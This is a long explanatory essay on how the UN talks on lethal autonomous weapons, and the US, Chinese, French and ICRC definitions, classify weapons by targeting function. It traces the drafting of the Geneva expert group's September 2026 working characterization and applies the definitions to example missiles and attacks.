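# How the UN talks on lethal autonomous weapons classify targeting functions, from fire-and-forget missiles to loitering munitions and active protection systems

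## The expert group in Geneva and the steps by which a weapon finds its target

A lethal autonomous weapon system is, roughly, a weapon that can pick out a target and attack it without a person intervening. Governments have discussed such weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts particular kinds of weapon. They have spent much of that time on which weapons count. Armed forces have for decades used missiles that steer themselves after launch, naval guns that fire automatically at incoming missiles, and mines that go off when a vehicle passes. Some newer explosive drones can circle over an area for hours before they dive. A description broad enough to cover all of these would put new rules on equipment that many armed forces regard as ordinary, while a very narrow one might cover nothing they own. In September 2026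 the Convention's Group of Governmental Experts, the body in which states hold these talks, agreed on a provisional description, called its working characterization. Whether a system fits it depends on whether the system can identify, select and engage a target without human intervention, and on whether a person chose the specific target.

### The Convention and the consensus rule

The Convention itself contains only general provisions. Its restrictions on weapons are in five protocols, which cover fragments that X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and explosives left behind after a war. A state that joins the Convention must accept at least two protocols, and each protocol binds only the states that have joined it. In May 2026 the laser protocol had 111 parties and the Convention had 128, according to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く*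 (2026), a Japanese news report on the Convention's latest conference. The 1995 laser protocol counts as a case in which states outlawed a weapon before any army had used it, and many governments would like to do so again.

The Convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal. In late 2021 the Group ended its last session before a major conference without agreeing on any recommendations. Acheson (2021), writing in *CCW Report, Vol. 9, No. 9* for the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom, a campaign group, blamed the states that are developing these weapons and "the tyranny of consensus". The UN General Assembly decides by vote instead. On 29 October 2026 its disarmament committee adopted a draft resolution calling on the Convention's parties to move to negotiations, by 163 votes to 5 with 9 abstentions. The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus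 and North Korea voted against, and China abstained. The vote shows broad support for negotiations but cannot open them in the Convention, because four of the five states that voted no are parties to it and can block consensus.

The consensus rule can still be defended. Japan argued in a 2024 submission to the UN that rules on these weapons will work only if the states with the advanced technology take part, and keeping them in the talks requires consensus. A protocol that the main producers refused to join would not restrict their weapons. Opponents of the rule usually reply that states concluded the treaties against anti-personnel mines (1997) and cluster munitions (2008) outside the Convention, after talks inside it had stalled or fallen short. But the United States, Russia and China have stayed out of both treaties, so the precedents support either side.

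### From informal meetings to an agreed report

The parties began with annual informal meetings of experts from 2014 to 2016. In December 2016 they created the Group at their Fifth Review Conference, as recorded in the United Nations' *Final Document of the Fifth Review Conference* (2016). The Group, which is open to every party, first met in November 2017. In 2019 it agreed on eleven guiding principles without settling how to define the weapons. Among the principles are that international humanitarian law (the law of armed conflict) applies fully to these weapons, and that people cannot hand their responsibility for using them to a machine.

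For some years the Group's mandate did not require it to say what an autonomous weapon is. In 2021 the parties asked it to "consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" (quoted in United Nations, 2022), which it could do without settling which weapons the measures would cover. The mandate of November 2023 required the Group to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (quoted in United Nations, 2025). "Instrument" here means any agreed text, from a binding protocol to a political declaration, and "elements" are its building blocks. The Group could not write these without some account of what an autonomous weapon is, so describing one became part of its job.

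From 2024 the Group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, led the work using a rolling text, a draft of the elements that he revised as the talks went on. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) begins with a description of the weapons, under a warning that "nothing has reached consensus until everything has reached consensus". The Group adopted its report on 4 September 2026, after thirty days of formal meetings over three years. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists the report as CCW/GGE.1/2026/3.

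A week later In den Bosch presented the report to the committee preparing the next Review Conference. According to an automatic transcript of that meeting, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the chair called the result "monumental" and listed the characterization first among the things agreed, as a common understanding of what the talks are about. Austria's delegate said the outcome fell well below expectations, because a few delegations had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute and important paragraphs had been removed. Both descriptions can be true, since the Group had produced a text that every party could accept after a decade of talks, partly by removing material that some parties opposed.

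### What the Seventh Review Conference decided

The conference met in Geneva from 16 November 2026 and finished after four in the morning on Saturday the 21st. Its official record is a final document that the parties adopted with oral amendments, and that the UN is to issue under the symbol CCW/CONF.VII/11. On autonomous weapons the parties did the following:

- They endorsed the elements in the Group's September report, the characterization included.
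- They gave the Group two more years, 2027 and 2028, with ten days of meetings in each, to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" on how international humanitarian law applies to these weapons and how states should carry it out.
- They left the legal status of that instrument open. The Group's report, due in 2028, is to contain a recommendation on its form, including whether the parties should adopt it as a binding protocol.

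The Group must report in 2028, but states did not agree to negotiate a treaty, and no rules need exist by then. The title of Farge's (2026) Reuters report, *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*, might give the impression that rules are due that year.

The word "negotiate" was removed from the draft on the last night of the talks, according to *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* by Løvold (2026), who followed that night from Geneva. A proposal to negotiate a protocol by 2028 had majority support early in the week. By Friday the draft referred to a "framework protocol", and then to an instrument with binding and non-binding parts. At about 2 a.m. the text still had the parties negotiating an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to that phrase and to "negotiate", and both were gone by 3:30.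 Løvold wants a treaty and relied partly on talk in the corridors, and the final document does not identify the states that objected. However, the conference's Swiss president, Julien Thöni, told AFP that some countries would not accept "negotiate" and settled for "elaborate" (*Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact*, 2026).

The verb "elaborate" in the current mandate is not very significant by itself, because the 2021 mandate also used it and produced no treaty. But the Group's task has changed. It was to elaborate possible measures in 2021 and formulate elements in 2023, and now it must draft the instrument. This is real progress, though each party can still block the next step.

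Russia opposed negotiations of any kind, while the United States was willing to have a non-binding document. Russia's objections to the rules of procedure also led the conference to lose some of its formal meetings. In September its delegate had argued that existing humanitarian law covers these weapons in full, that nobody has made a convincing case for new restrictions, and that each state should choose its own forms of human control. In a working paper of 4 November, which 日本時事新聞 summarised, Washington argued that states can revise a non-binding text as technology changes and can apply it at once, without waiting for ratification. It proposed a first version by the end of 2029. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama instead asked for twenty-five days of negotiation in 2027 and a draft protocol that same year. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted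 98 states that supported or were open to negotiating a binding instrument, according to the legal news service Jurist.

Everyone in the talks accepts that the law of war applies to autonomous weapons, and the Group's report affirms it. But the majority argues that the people who wrote that law did not have automated targeting in mind, so its general duties leave too much open. Looking at how an attack runs shows what those duties leave open.

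### One attack, step by step

Suppose a commander learns that an enemy's lorry-mounted air-defence radar is somewhere in a valley. The attack on it can be divided into seven steps, and either a person or a machine can carry out nearly all of them.

| Step | What happens | If a person does it | If a machine does it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find | Something turns up in the valley | A scout or drone pilot spots a vehicle | A sensor detects heat, movement or a radar signal |
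| Identify | The object becomes a radar lorry and not a milk lorry | An analyst studies the picture | Software compares the signal with a target profile |
| Select | This lorry, out of everything in view, becomes the target | The commander picks it | The weapon's software picks an object that fits |
| Approve | The attack gets its go-ahead | The commander weighs the risks and gives the order | No real equivalent; an earlier order to switch the system on has to serve |
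| Launch | The weapon leaves its launcher, or the gun fires | An operator presses the button | The system fires when its conditions are met |
| Guide | The weapon flies to the target | An operator steers by video or holds a laser on the lorry | A seeker or satellite navigation steers it |
| Strike | The warhead goes off | An operator may be able to call it off until the last moments | A fuse sets it off |

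A target profile is the set of sensed characteristics, such as shape, heat or radar signal, that a weapon treats as signs of a target. The Group's characterization uses three verbs for the steps of an attack. To identify is to recognise an object as a target, to select is to choose it for attack, and to engage is to apply force to it. The characterization has no separate verbs for finding, approving, launching or guiding. A missile that guides itself to a lorry automates much of the attack, but a person may still have identified and selected the lorry.

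The table also makes the order of the steps look more fixed than it is. The attack on the valley could happen in two ways. In one, a drone pilot finds the lorry, the commander sees the picture, chooses that lorry and approves the attack, and a missile flies to it. In the other, the commander knows only that there is a radar somewhere in the valley. She approves the attack and launches a weapon that finds, identifies and selects the target itself. A person approved both attacks, and the warhead may be the same, but only in the first did the commander choose a specific target. In the second she approved an attack on whatever in the valley fit the profile during that flight. If a second radar is parked beside a clinic, she may have approved an attack on that one without knowing it exists.

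It is more useful to ask which targeting steps came after the last human decision, and how much the person knew when making it, than to ask whether there was a "human in the loop". A human is nearly always involved at some step.

### The rules that any attack must meet

International humanitarian law applies to every attack, whatever the weapon. Distinction requires the parties to a conflict to aim only at combatants and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack if the civilian harm that the attacker expects would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. Precautions require attackers to do what is feasible to verify the target, to choose means and timing that spare civilians, and to call off the attack if the target turns out not to be military or the harm would be excessive. People must carry out these duties, and they need facts about a particular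 place and time to do so. A commander who chose the lorry from a picture can ask who is standing near it. If she instead sends a weapon to search for a target, she has to answer for every place it might strike before she knows which one it will be, which may be easy over open sea but close to impossible in a town.

### What it means to be covered or left out

Fitting the characterization does not make a weapon unlawful. Thöni told AFP that the work ahead should establish which weapons humanitarian law forbids and which ones states may keep but regulate. Even the advocates of prohibition do not want to ban everything in the category. The UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, for example, wants bans on autonomous weapons that target people and on those whose effects humans cannot adequately understand, predict or control, according to *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards,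 2026). Neither ban would cover an autonomous weapon that predictably attacks only incoming missiles. Such a weapon would instead be subject to requirements for human judgment and control, and to limits on where, for how long and against what a commander may use it.

Being left out has larger, though less visible, consequences. A system outside the description remains subject to the general law, but a later rule based on the September text will not cover it unless states reopen the description, which requires consensus. The Convention's protocol on incendiary weapons has a similar gap. It covers munitions designed primarily to set fire to objects or burn people, and it expressly excludes those that burn only incidentally, such as smoke and illumination rounds. White phosphorus shells designed to make smoke therefore fall outside it, although white phosphorus can burn a person to the bone.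 An army that fires them over a town may well break the general rules on attacks, but not the protocol. Some states have pressed for years at the Convention's meetings to revisit the definition, but they have never found consensus to change it.

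## How the United States, China, France and the Red Cross drew the line

Several participants in the talks had their own definitions long before the Group agreed on a description in 2026. The US Department of Defense wrote one for its armed forces in 2012. China, France and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of armed conflict, brought theirs to Geneva. The definitions differ on fairly ordinary weapons as well as futuristic ones. For example, a crew may fire a missile towards a stretch of countryside, where its seeker, the sensor in its nose, switches on and searches for a tank. The missile then steers into the first one the seeker recognises. Some definitions would count this missile as an autonomous weapon and others would not, which affects what its owner has to do about it.

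### The United States: who selected the target

The American definition is in Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's internal policy on autonomy in weapons. The policy dates from November 2012, and its latest published version seems to be the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). Garamone (2023) reported for the department, in *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*, that this revision left the core of the policy unchanged. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), but no new text appears to have come out by early December.

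The 2023 version has three classes:

- An autonomous weapon system is one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator".
- An operator-supervised autonomous weapon system does the same, but an operator can step in and stop an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. It still counts as autonomous.
- A semi-autonomous weapon system is "intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected.

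Selecting targets is the only function of a semi-autonomous weapon that a person must perform. The weapon itself may find, track and identify possible targets, point them out to the operator, rank the ones the operator has selected, time the shot and steer itself to the target.

Fire-and-forget munitions need no guidance from their operator after launch. If the seeker is already tracking the chosen tank at launch, a person has clearly selected the target. This is less clear for munitions that lock on after launch, because the seeker acquires a target in flight with nobody watching. The department classes these as semi-autonomous too, provided they rely on tactics, techniques and procedures that "maximize the probability that the only targets within the seeker's acquisition basket" are ones an operator selected. The acquisition basket is the area the seeker covers when it switches on. A crew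 might meet this condition by aiming at a target it has just sighted, or by waiting until other vehicles have left the road.

So a missile's class depends partly on how people use it, and the same missile could be semi-autonomous in one attack and autonomous in the next. The condition is also rather loose, because the directive requires maximising a probability but sets no minimum, and in bad circumstances the highest achievable probability may not be very high.

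The definition of a "specific target group" is stricter. A particular formation of enemy tanks or flight of aircraft qualifies, but a model of tank does not. Without this rule, a commander could claim to have selected every tank of a given type in the country, and hardly any weapon would count as autonomous.

The directive forbids none of the three classes, but a weapon's class determines how much scrutiny it gets. An autonomous weapon normally needs the approval of two under secretaries of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff before formal development, and a similar panel must approve it again before the forces field it. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from this review, as are operator-supervised weapons for local defence against "time-critical or saturation attacks", which are too fast or too numerous for people to pick out each target. The exemption for supervised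 weapons applies only to the defence of occupied bases and of vehicles, ships and aircraft with people on board, and only if the weapon fires at equipment, not people. A separate exemption covers the defence of uncrewed vehicles and vessels. An automatic gun that shoots down incoming missiles is therefore an autonomous weapon in the American scheme but needs no senior review. The deputy secretary can also waive the review in cases of urgent military need. The directive does not cover mines or munitions that an operator guides by laser or wire.

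The United States defended this focus on the user in *Characteristics of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2017), a paper for the Group's first meeting. It argued that the law of war applies the same way whether a rocket burns solid or liquid fuel, and that the sophistication of a weapon's software should make no difference either. In its view, the important considerations were how people use the weapon and what they expect it to do. It also thought that the Group did not need a working definition, and that drafting one with a ban in mind would be premature.

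The point about software seems right, since a crude mine can attack the wrong vehicle as easily as an advanced drone can. But a definition that depends on use is hard for outsiders to check. Some weapons can already operate fully autonomously but count as semi-autonomous "by doctrine and policy alone", according to Just Security's July 2026 article *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*. This is tolerable within one army, because the Pentagon can inspect its own training manuals and its commanders may not use a weapon outside its approved class without specific permission. Under a treaty, other states would have to take the manuals on trust.

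Human Rights Watch (2023) called the revised directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks of these weapons. Another weakness, illustrated by the events of 2026, is that a government can rewrite its own policy whenever it likes. In a letter to the defence secretary, Senator Gallego (2026) asked what would protect American and allied troops if a rapid revision shortened testing or limited the judgement of commanders and operators. In January the secretary had already told the department to require AI vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their models. According to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, this order implied that the department would reassess its earlier restraints.

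### China: five features at once

China approached the question from the other end, by describing the worst case. In China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022), the government divided autonomous weapons into unacceptable and acceptable ones and gave five basic characteristics of the unacceptable kind:

1. Lethality: the weapon carries enough explosive, or has other sufficient means, to kill.
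2. Autonomy: there is no human intervention or control during the entire process of carrying out a task.
3. Impossibility of termination: once the weapon has started, nobody can stop it.
4. Indiscriminate killing: the weapon kills and maims regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets.
5. Evolution: the weapon learns from its environment and expands its functions beyond what people expected.

China suggested that states could prohibit weapons with all five characteristics, on the model of the Convention's protocol on blinding lasers. The *CCW Report* on the 2022 session, published by Reaching Critical Will, the disarmament programme of the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom, pointed out that a weapon would need all five to be covered. A weapon that nobody can stop and that kills regardless of its target would not be banned if it did not also learn.

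This ban seems to cover no weapon that an army would want. An army has little use for a device that it cannot switch off and that would kill its own soldiers as readily as the enemy's. Humanitarian law already prohibits weapons that are indiscriminate by nature, so the fourth feature alone makes a weapon unlawful. The second may be impossible to meet if switching the weapon on counts as part of the task. China also described the list as "not limited to" these five features, which leaves room for more conditions.

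Some weapons also fit neither of the Chinese paper's two categories. The paper defines an acceptable weapon as one that may be highly autonomous but is always under human control, and that people can suspend at any time. A torpedo that nobody can recall, but that attacks only warships and never learns, falls outside both categories because people cannot suspend it and it lacks two of the five features that together define an unacceptable weapon.

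A 2018 Chinese proposal used nearly the same five features as the 2022 paper, but to define lethal autonomous weapons as a whole, according to the online essay *China's position on autonomous weapons*. Writing in Lawfare that year, Kania observed that this definition was very narrow, with many exclusions. She also noted that China had supported a binding protocol in 2016 but left that support out of its April 2018 paper, days before its delegation called for a ban. By 2022 China was using the five features to define only the unacceptable weapons. This was an improvement because it left other autonomous weapons as a category that states might regulate.

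In its paper, China described an attack as a sequence of observation, orientation, decision and action. It argued that autonomy in some of these steps need not make the effects indiscriminate, so general prohibitions could undermine legitimate defence. For weapons it considered acceptable, China favoured regulation by category, with each country deciding on its own measures.

SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, objects separately to the first feature because lethality concerns how people use a weapon and what effects it has, not how engineers designed it. China answered that the Convention does not aim to prohibit all conventional weapons, and that straying from lethality in the discussion would go against the Convention's goal. This argument is odd because China takes the laser protocol as its model, and that protocol prohibits weapons for blinding people, whether or not they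 kill anyone.

China's third and fifth features do identify legitimate concerns. The ICRC also holds that a weapon whose functioning can change after activation, through machine learning, would likely be indiscriminate by nature. But the ICRC would prohibit such a weapon for that reason alone, whereas China would prohibit it only if it also had the other four features.

### France: fully and partially autonomous

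At the Group's first meeting, France and Italy argued that autonomous weapons were solely a future technology, and Egypt replied that existing systems could count too, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report* on that session. France later accommodated both views by creating two classes in its *Possible consensus recommendations in relation to the clarification, consideration and development* (2021).

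France proposed that states commit never to develop, acquire or use "fully" autonomous lethal weapons, which can act without any human supervision or dependence on a chain of command. They do this by setting their own objectives, or by changing their initial programme or mission framework without human validation. For "partially" autonomous lethal weapons, France proposed national measures, including legal reviews, testing, training and sufficient human control throughout the weapon's life. These weapons can make their own decisions in critical functions such as identification, classification, interception and engagement, but a commander has assessed the situation and assigned them tasks within a specific framework.

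The French term "partially autonomous" sounds like the American "semi-autonomous", but the definitions are very different. A partially autonomous weapon may select targets itself, provided that it stays within the mission it was given, whereas a semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. Most weapons that the Pentagon calls autonomous would therefore be only partially autonomous under the French definition. An article in War on the Rocks compared the two terms, while noting that their definitions differ.

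The class of weapons France would prohibit, like the one on the Chinese list, may have no members. The War on the Rocks article addressed the objection that a definition limited to fully autonomous weapons is too narrow. The French Defence Ethics Committee's *Opinion on the integration of autonomy into lethal weapon systems* gives a reason to suspect the class is empty, though the committee was criticizing loose vocabulary. The committee stressed that an "autonomous" system does not define its own rules, because it runs on software whose rules were written by people, including any rule that lets the system disregard the others. On this view, a weapon changes its mission only if somebody gave it permission to. France could reply that it wants states to renounce giving such permission. That is reasonable, but it has little bearing on the missiles and drones that armies are buying.

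Most of the regulation therefore has to come from the lower tier, which France and its partners have made more demanding over time. Finland, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway, Spain and Sweden's *Working paper* (2022) used the two tiers as its basis. So did a joint text by France and six other European states, which France attached to its submission to the UN Secretary-General, *Resolution 78/241 "Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems"* (2024). The joint text applies to systems that can "identify, select, track, and apply force to targets" without further human intervention, which is close to the three verbs the Group later adopted. It would also prohibit weapons that are inherently indiscriminate or whose effects people cannot limit, anticipate and control. For everything else in its scope, states would have to control or limit the types of target, and the duration, area and scale of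 the operation.

France argued for keeping the lower tier legal on the grounds that autonomy can give commanders a more precise picture of a situation, reduce the risk of harm to civilians and protect soldiers. It excluded "automated systems" from the scope, but the 2021 paper has no test for telling an automated weapon from a partially autonomous one, so a state could keep a weapon out of the rules by calling it automated. The ICRC (2016) had already reported that many experts see no clear technical difference between "highly automated" and "autonomous" weapons.

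### The Red Cross: the critical functions

The ICRC avoids that dispute because its definition contains no degrees of autonomy. *Autonomous weapons* (2014), its statement to the first meeting of experts, described such weapons as those with autonomy in the "critical functions" of acquiring, tracking, selecting and attacking targets. By 2016 the ICRC had grouped these functions into two, selecting and attacking. Selecting covers searching for, detecting, identifying, tracking and choosing a target, and attacking covers any use of force against it. Under this definition, a weapon that does both without human intervention is autonomous, however simple its electronics.

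The current version, in the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), adds that a person activates the weapon, and something in the environment then triggers the strike when sensor readings match a generalized target profile. Mines fit this description. So do sensor-fused munitions, close-in weapon systems, active protection systems and some loitering munitions, at least in some modes. A weapon that only navigates by itself, or that locks on to a pre-defined target, does not fit.

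The ICRC's definition is deliberately broad. In 2016 it argued that covering existing weapons, not only future ones, allows states to study what makes some existing weapons acceptable. Many fire only at incoming projectiles, over a limited area and for a limited time, and a person can switch them off. Rules for newer weapons can start from those limits.

The ICRC also makes a legal argument. The person who activates such a weapon, like the commander who sends a weapon to search the valley, does not know what it will strike. The ICRC therefore treats each strike as an attack that begins at activation, the last moment when a person can make the legal judgement, and that judgement has to cover every strike the weapon might make. The ICRC's scheme protects that judgement, and the American condition about the seeker's basket has a similar purpose. But the Pentagon uses the commander's precautions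 to decide whether a weapon is autonomous, while the ICRC classifies the weapon first and then asks what precautions it needs.

The ICRC defines autonomous weapons broadly, but it wants to ban only those that are unpredictable or that target people, and to restrict the rest. Türk wants much the same two bans. The definition covers both a pressure-triggered mine and a drone that recognises vehicles by their images. The usual complaint is that this is too broad to be useful, and some states prefer a narrower definition aimed at the weapons of greatest concern. That complaint would be decisive if the ICRC wanted to ban everything the definition covers.

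A more serious problem is that the definition leaves out weapons whose targets a person approves without time to think. If software proposes a target and an officer approves it after two seconds, the weapon is not autonomous, because a person has intervened. The ICRC's 2026 paper excludes such decision-support tools from its scope. The American definition has the same problem, because an operator can "select" a target that a machine has already picked out and ranked.

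### One missile under four definitions

Suppose the missile crew has a report of enemy tanks of a certain model somewhere in an area five kilometres across. The missile is a single-use weapon with fixed software, and the crew cannot recall it. The table shows how each scheme classifies this launch and two variations. In the first variation, scouts have reported a particular column of tanks, and the crew aims and times the shot so that the seeker will probably detect only that column. In the second, the crew is again targeting any tank of that model but can abort the attack by radio.

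| | Any tank in the area | A reported column | Any tank, with an abort link |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Autonomous; needs senior review | Semi-autonomous; no senior review | Autonomous, and operator-supervised if the link works in time; still needs senior review |
| China | Neither unacceptable nor clearly acceptable | No change | Acceptable, if it stays under human control and its use is lawful |
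| France | Partially autonomous, or automated and out of scope | No change | No change |
| ICRC | Autonomous | Probably autonomous | Autonomous, with human supervision |

In the first launch, no operator has selected a target under the US definition, because a model of tank is not a specific target group. The missile still needs senior review despite its abort link, because the exemption is for local defence and this missile is used to attack.

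China's classification of the missile depends on the link. Without it, the missile is lethal, its operators cannot stop it, and it is arguably free of human control during its task. But it can never count as unacceptable under China's definition, because it looks only for tanks and does not learn.

Under the French classification, the missile's status depends on how its functions are described. It is not fully autonomous, because it does not set its own objectives or rewrite its mission. Its owner might say that comparing a heat image with a stored profile is mere automation. A critic would say that the missile has decision-making autonomy in identification and engagement, two of the functions France lists. I think the critic has the better case, since the 2024 joint text covers any system that identifies and selects targets after activation, but that text also excludes automated systems.

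In 2016 the ICRC described almost exactly this missile when it wrote of weapons that people fire into a target area, where the weapons select and attack a target. The ICRC would allow the launch only under restrictions. Civilians would have to be absent, and the lack of any way to intervene would count heavily against the missile. The classification is less certain when the crew fires at a reported column. The seeker still selects which tank to hit by matching a profile, although one could argue that the crew pre-defined the target by specifying the column.

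The American and ICRC definitions give different answers for this column, and neither is obviously wrong. The crew knows which tanks it is attacking and can find out what is near them, which is most of what the law requires of it. But that knowledge becomes less reliable the longer the flight lasts. After thirty seconds, the column will be roughly where the scouts saw it, but after twenty minutes the tanks may have driven on. The seeker may then switch on over a different unit, or over a farmer's tractor that is warm enough and about the right size.

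## The working characterization adopted in September 2026

A crew that fires a missile at a reported column of tanks is using a semi-autonomous weapon under the American directive, and probably an autonomous one under the ICRC's definition. The Group needed a description that states on both sides of such disagreements could accept, and it settled on the one in paragraph 25 of its September 2026 report. That description looks at what a weapon can do without a person, as the ICRC's does, but makes an exception, as the American directive does, for attacks in which people have chosen the target themselves.

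The last meeting ran into the early hours of 5 September, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). The official adoption date is still 4 September, presumably because the Chair, In den Bosch, proposed that evening to "stop the clock", a custom that lets diplomats finish late without changing the date.

The authoritative wording of paragraph 25 is in the report itself. In den Bosch described the paragraph's main features to delegations shortly before the adoption. The drafts of 31 August include the surrounding clauses, though delegations were still changing words that week. The debates are recorded mainly in automatic transcripts, such as the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), which can contain errors in small words.

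### The opening sentence and subparagraphs (a), (b) and (c)

The opening sentence describes a lethal autonomous weapon system, within the Convention's scope, as a combination of one or more weapons and technological components. The combination must be able to identify, select and engage a target without intervention by a human operating the system. All three functions must be present, so a missile that only steers itself to a lorry an officer has chosen does not qualify. Only intervention by someone operating the system counts, which excludes the engineers who wrote its software years earlier.

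Subparagraph (a) deals with people who influenced the choice of target before the weapon struck. Under its first sentence, a system stays in the category even if a human determined "a set of potential targets or characteristics thereof" by designing the system, programming it or in some other way. Somebody has to tell almost any weapon what to look for, so without this sentence an owner could argue that its system falls outside the category because the programmers had already chosen the targets.

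The second sentence of (a) excludes a system from the characterization when "the personnel planning, deciding upon or carrying out the attack" determine the specific target, or specific group of targets, it will engage. Delegations argued for most of a day about how large and how loosely defined such a group could be. Brazil also wanted the exclusion to depend on whether the personnel had determined the time and circumstances of the engagement, because some munitions can search for hours.

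Subparagraph (b) concerns the word "lethal". A system remains in the category even when a particular use of it only injures people or damages objects. A drone that wrecks an unattended radar is therefore still a lethal autonomous weapon system.

Subparagraph (c) leaves the characterization open to future understandings and changes, including decisions to include or exclude certain types of system. Pakistan valued this because the Group could adopt an imperfect description and improve it in negotiations. Norway also took some comfort in it, but warned that "once a ceiling has been set, it is hard to change". Norway's caution seems justified, since any change needs consensus.

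The paragraph imposes no obligations. France, which supported the text, argued that the description could therefore be broad and neutral about technology, since the prohibitions and restrictions come later in the report. Chile added that the description is not limited to systems with artificial intelligence. A simple electronic device could qualify if it performs the three functions.

### Four questions to ask about a weapon

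Taken in order, the clauses give a test for deciding whether the characterization covers a weapon in a given attack:

1. What is the system? Start with the weapon and add the technological components that operate together with it, even if they are in separate units.
2. Can that system identify, select and engage a target without intervention by a human being operating it? If a person has to perform any of the three functions, the system is outside.
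3. Can it engage with lethal force? If it can, it does not matter that a particular use might only injure someone or destroy an object.
4. For this attack, did the people planning it, deciding on it or carrying it out determine the specific target or specific group of targets? If they did, the system is outside. If they only gave it a target profile or a category of objects, it is inside.

The first three questions are about the system, and the fourth is about an attack. For example, an army might put a gun on a border tower, with a camera and software that pick out people who approach so that the gun can aim at them. Normally an officer watches the screen and decides whom to shoot, but a switch lets the gun fire by itself. The answer to the first question is a tower with a gun, and the answers to the second and third are yes. These answers hold even while the switch is off, because the system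 is capable of picking out people, deciding whom to shoot and firing by itself. The fourth question excludes an attack in which the officer chooses the person and fires, but the gun falls within the characterization when the officer turns the switch and leaves.

So the same weapon can fall inside the characterization in one attack and outside it in the next, much as under the American directive. But American weapons that count as semi-autonomous only by doctrine still meet the first three conditions of paragraph 25, and their owner must point to people who determined a specific target in that particular attack.

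This makes it hard to apply rules that take effect before any attack, such as rules on testing, because nobody on a test range has planned an attack and the fourth question has no answer yet. The most sensible reading is that a state should treat a system as covered at that stage if it meets the first three conditions and somebody could use it without choosing a specific target. Otherwise a manufacturer could avoid the testing rules by promising that every future commander will choose a specific target.

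### From "select and engage" to three verbs

The characterization took two years of drafting. In den Bosch introduced his rolling text at the Group's second session of 2024. After that session, Varella (2024) wrote in *CCW Report, Vol. 12, No. 3* that the Group "couldn't be further away from agreeing to a meaningful outcome". The drafts of 2024 and early 2025 relied mainly on selecting and engaging targets. Norway later recalled that these drafts included identifying a target as an alternative, so a weapon did not have to identify targets as well as select and engage them.

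The verb "identify" caused trouble in the session of 1–5 September 2025 because delegations could read it in two ways. On the ordinary reading, a weapon identifies a target when it compares what its sensors pick up with a profile that people gave it, as the weapon in the valley attack does when it recognises a radar signal. On a narrower reading, a weapon identifies targets only if it builds its own profile of what counts as a target. Nearly all existing weapons use profiles that people have written, so requiring identification in the narrow sense would leave the category almost as empty as China's list of unacceptable weapons.

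The Chair issued papers on three successive days, the last of them on the critical functions (Reaching Critical Will, *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*, 2025). On the Friday, delegations discussed wording from the ICRC (Varella, *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*, 2025). The solution was to accept "identify" as a requirement but make clear that setting a target's characteristics in advance does not by itself take a weapon out of the category, which rules out the narrow reading. The argument continued, and a month later Liu still listed the definition among the main disagreements (*International Regulation of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, 2025).

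Norway called the acceptance of "identify" as a requirement "a big concession", but said it could agree to the requirement because of the safeguard in (a). It was less happy when the Chair then added an exclusion to the safeguard.

| Date | Stage | Main wording or change |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 to May 2025 | Rolling text | The weapon must select and engage; identifying is only an alternative |
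| 3–5 September 2025 | Papers from the Chair and wording from the ICRC | Dispute over what "identify" means |
| 18 December 2025 | Rolling text | "Identify, select, and engage" become joint requirements for a "functionally integrated" combination |
| March 2026 | Suggestion by the Chair | Exclusion if personnel choose the specific target or targets |
| 5 June 2026 | Rolling text, which became part of the draft report of 7 July | The exclusion also covers a group of targets; "functionally integrated" now describes the components |
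| 11 August 2026 | Additional suggestions by the Chair | "Specific" also goes before "group of targets" |
| 31 August 2026 | Compromise by the Chair | "Operate together" and "with lethal force" come in, and "can" goes out |
| 4 September 2026 | Text before the Group for adoption | "Is capable of" |

Many governments would have kept the June text. Brazil, speaking for 39 parties on 31 August, said it was a sufficient basis for negotiations, and Algeria said much the same for the African parties. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) described the characterization in the July draft as "workable and principled" and urged states not to narrow it. Norway belonged to Brazil's group but regarded the June version as "a marked step back". It argued that once states knew what the rules would be, they could narrow a broad description much more easily than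 they could widen a narrow one.

States then objected separately to the two sentences of (a). China proposed deleting the first because it was vague and might cover missiles that do involve human intervention. The United States wanted to remove "or characteristics thereof" as redundant. It also pointed out that the enemy who builds a tank sets the tank's characteristics, while the programmer of a weapon sets the criteria by which it attacks. This point about wording is fair, but the intended meaning is clear enough.

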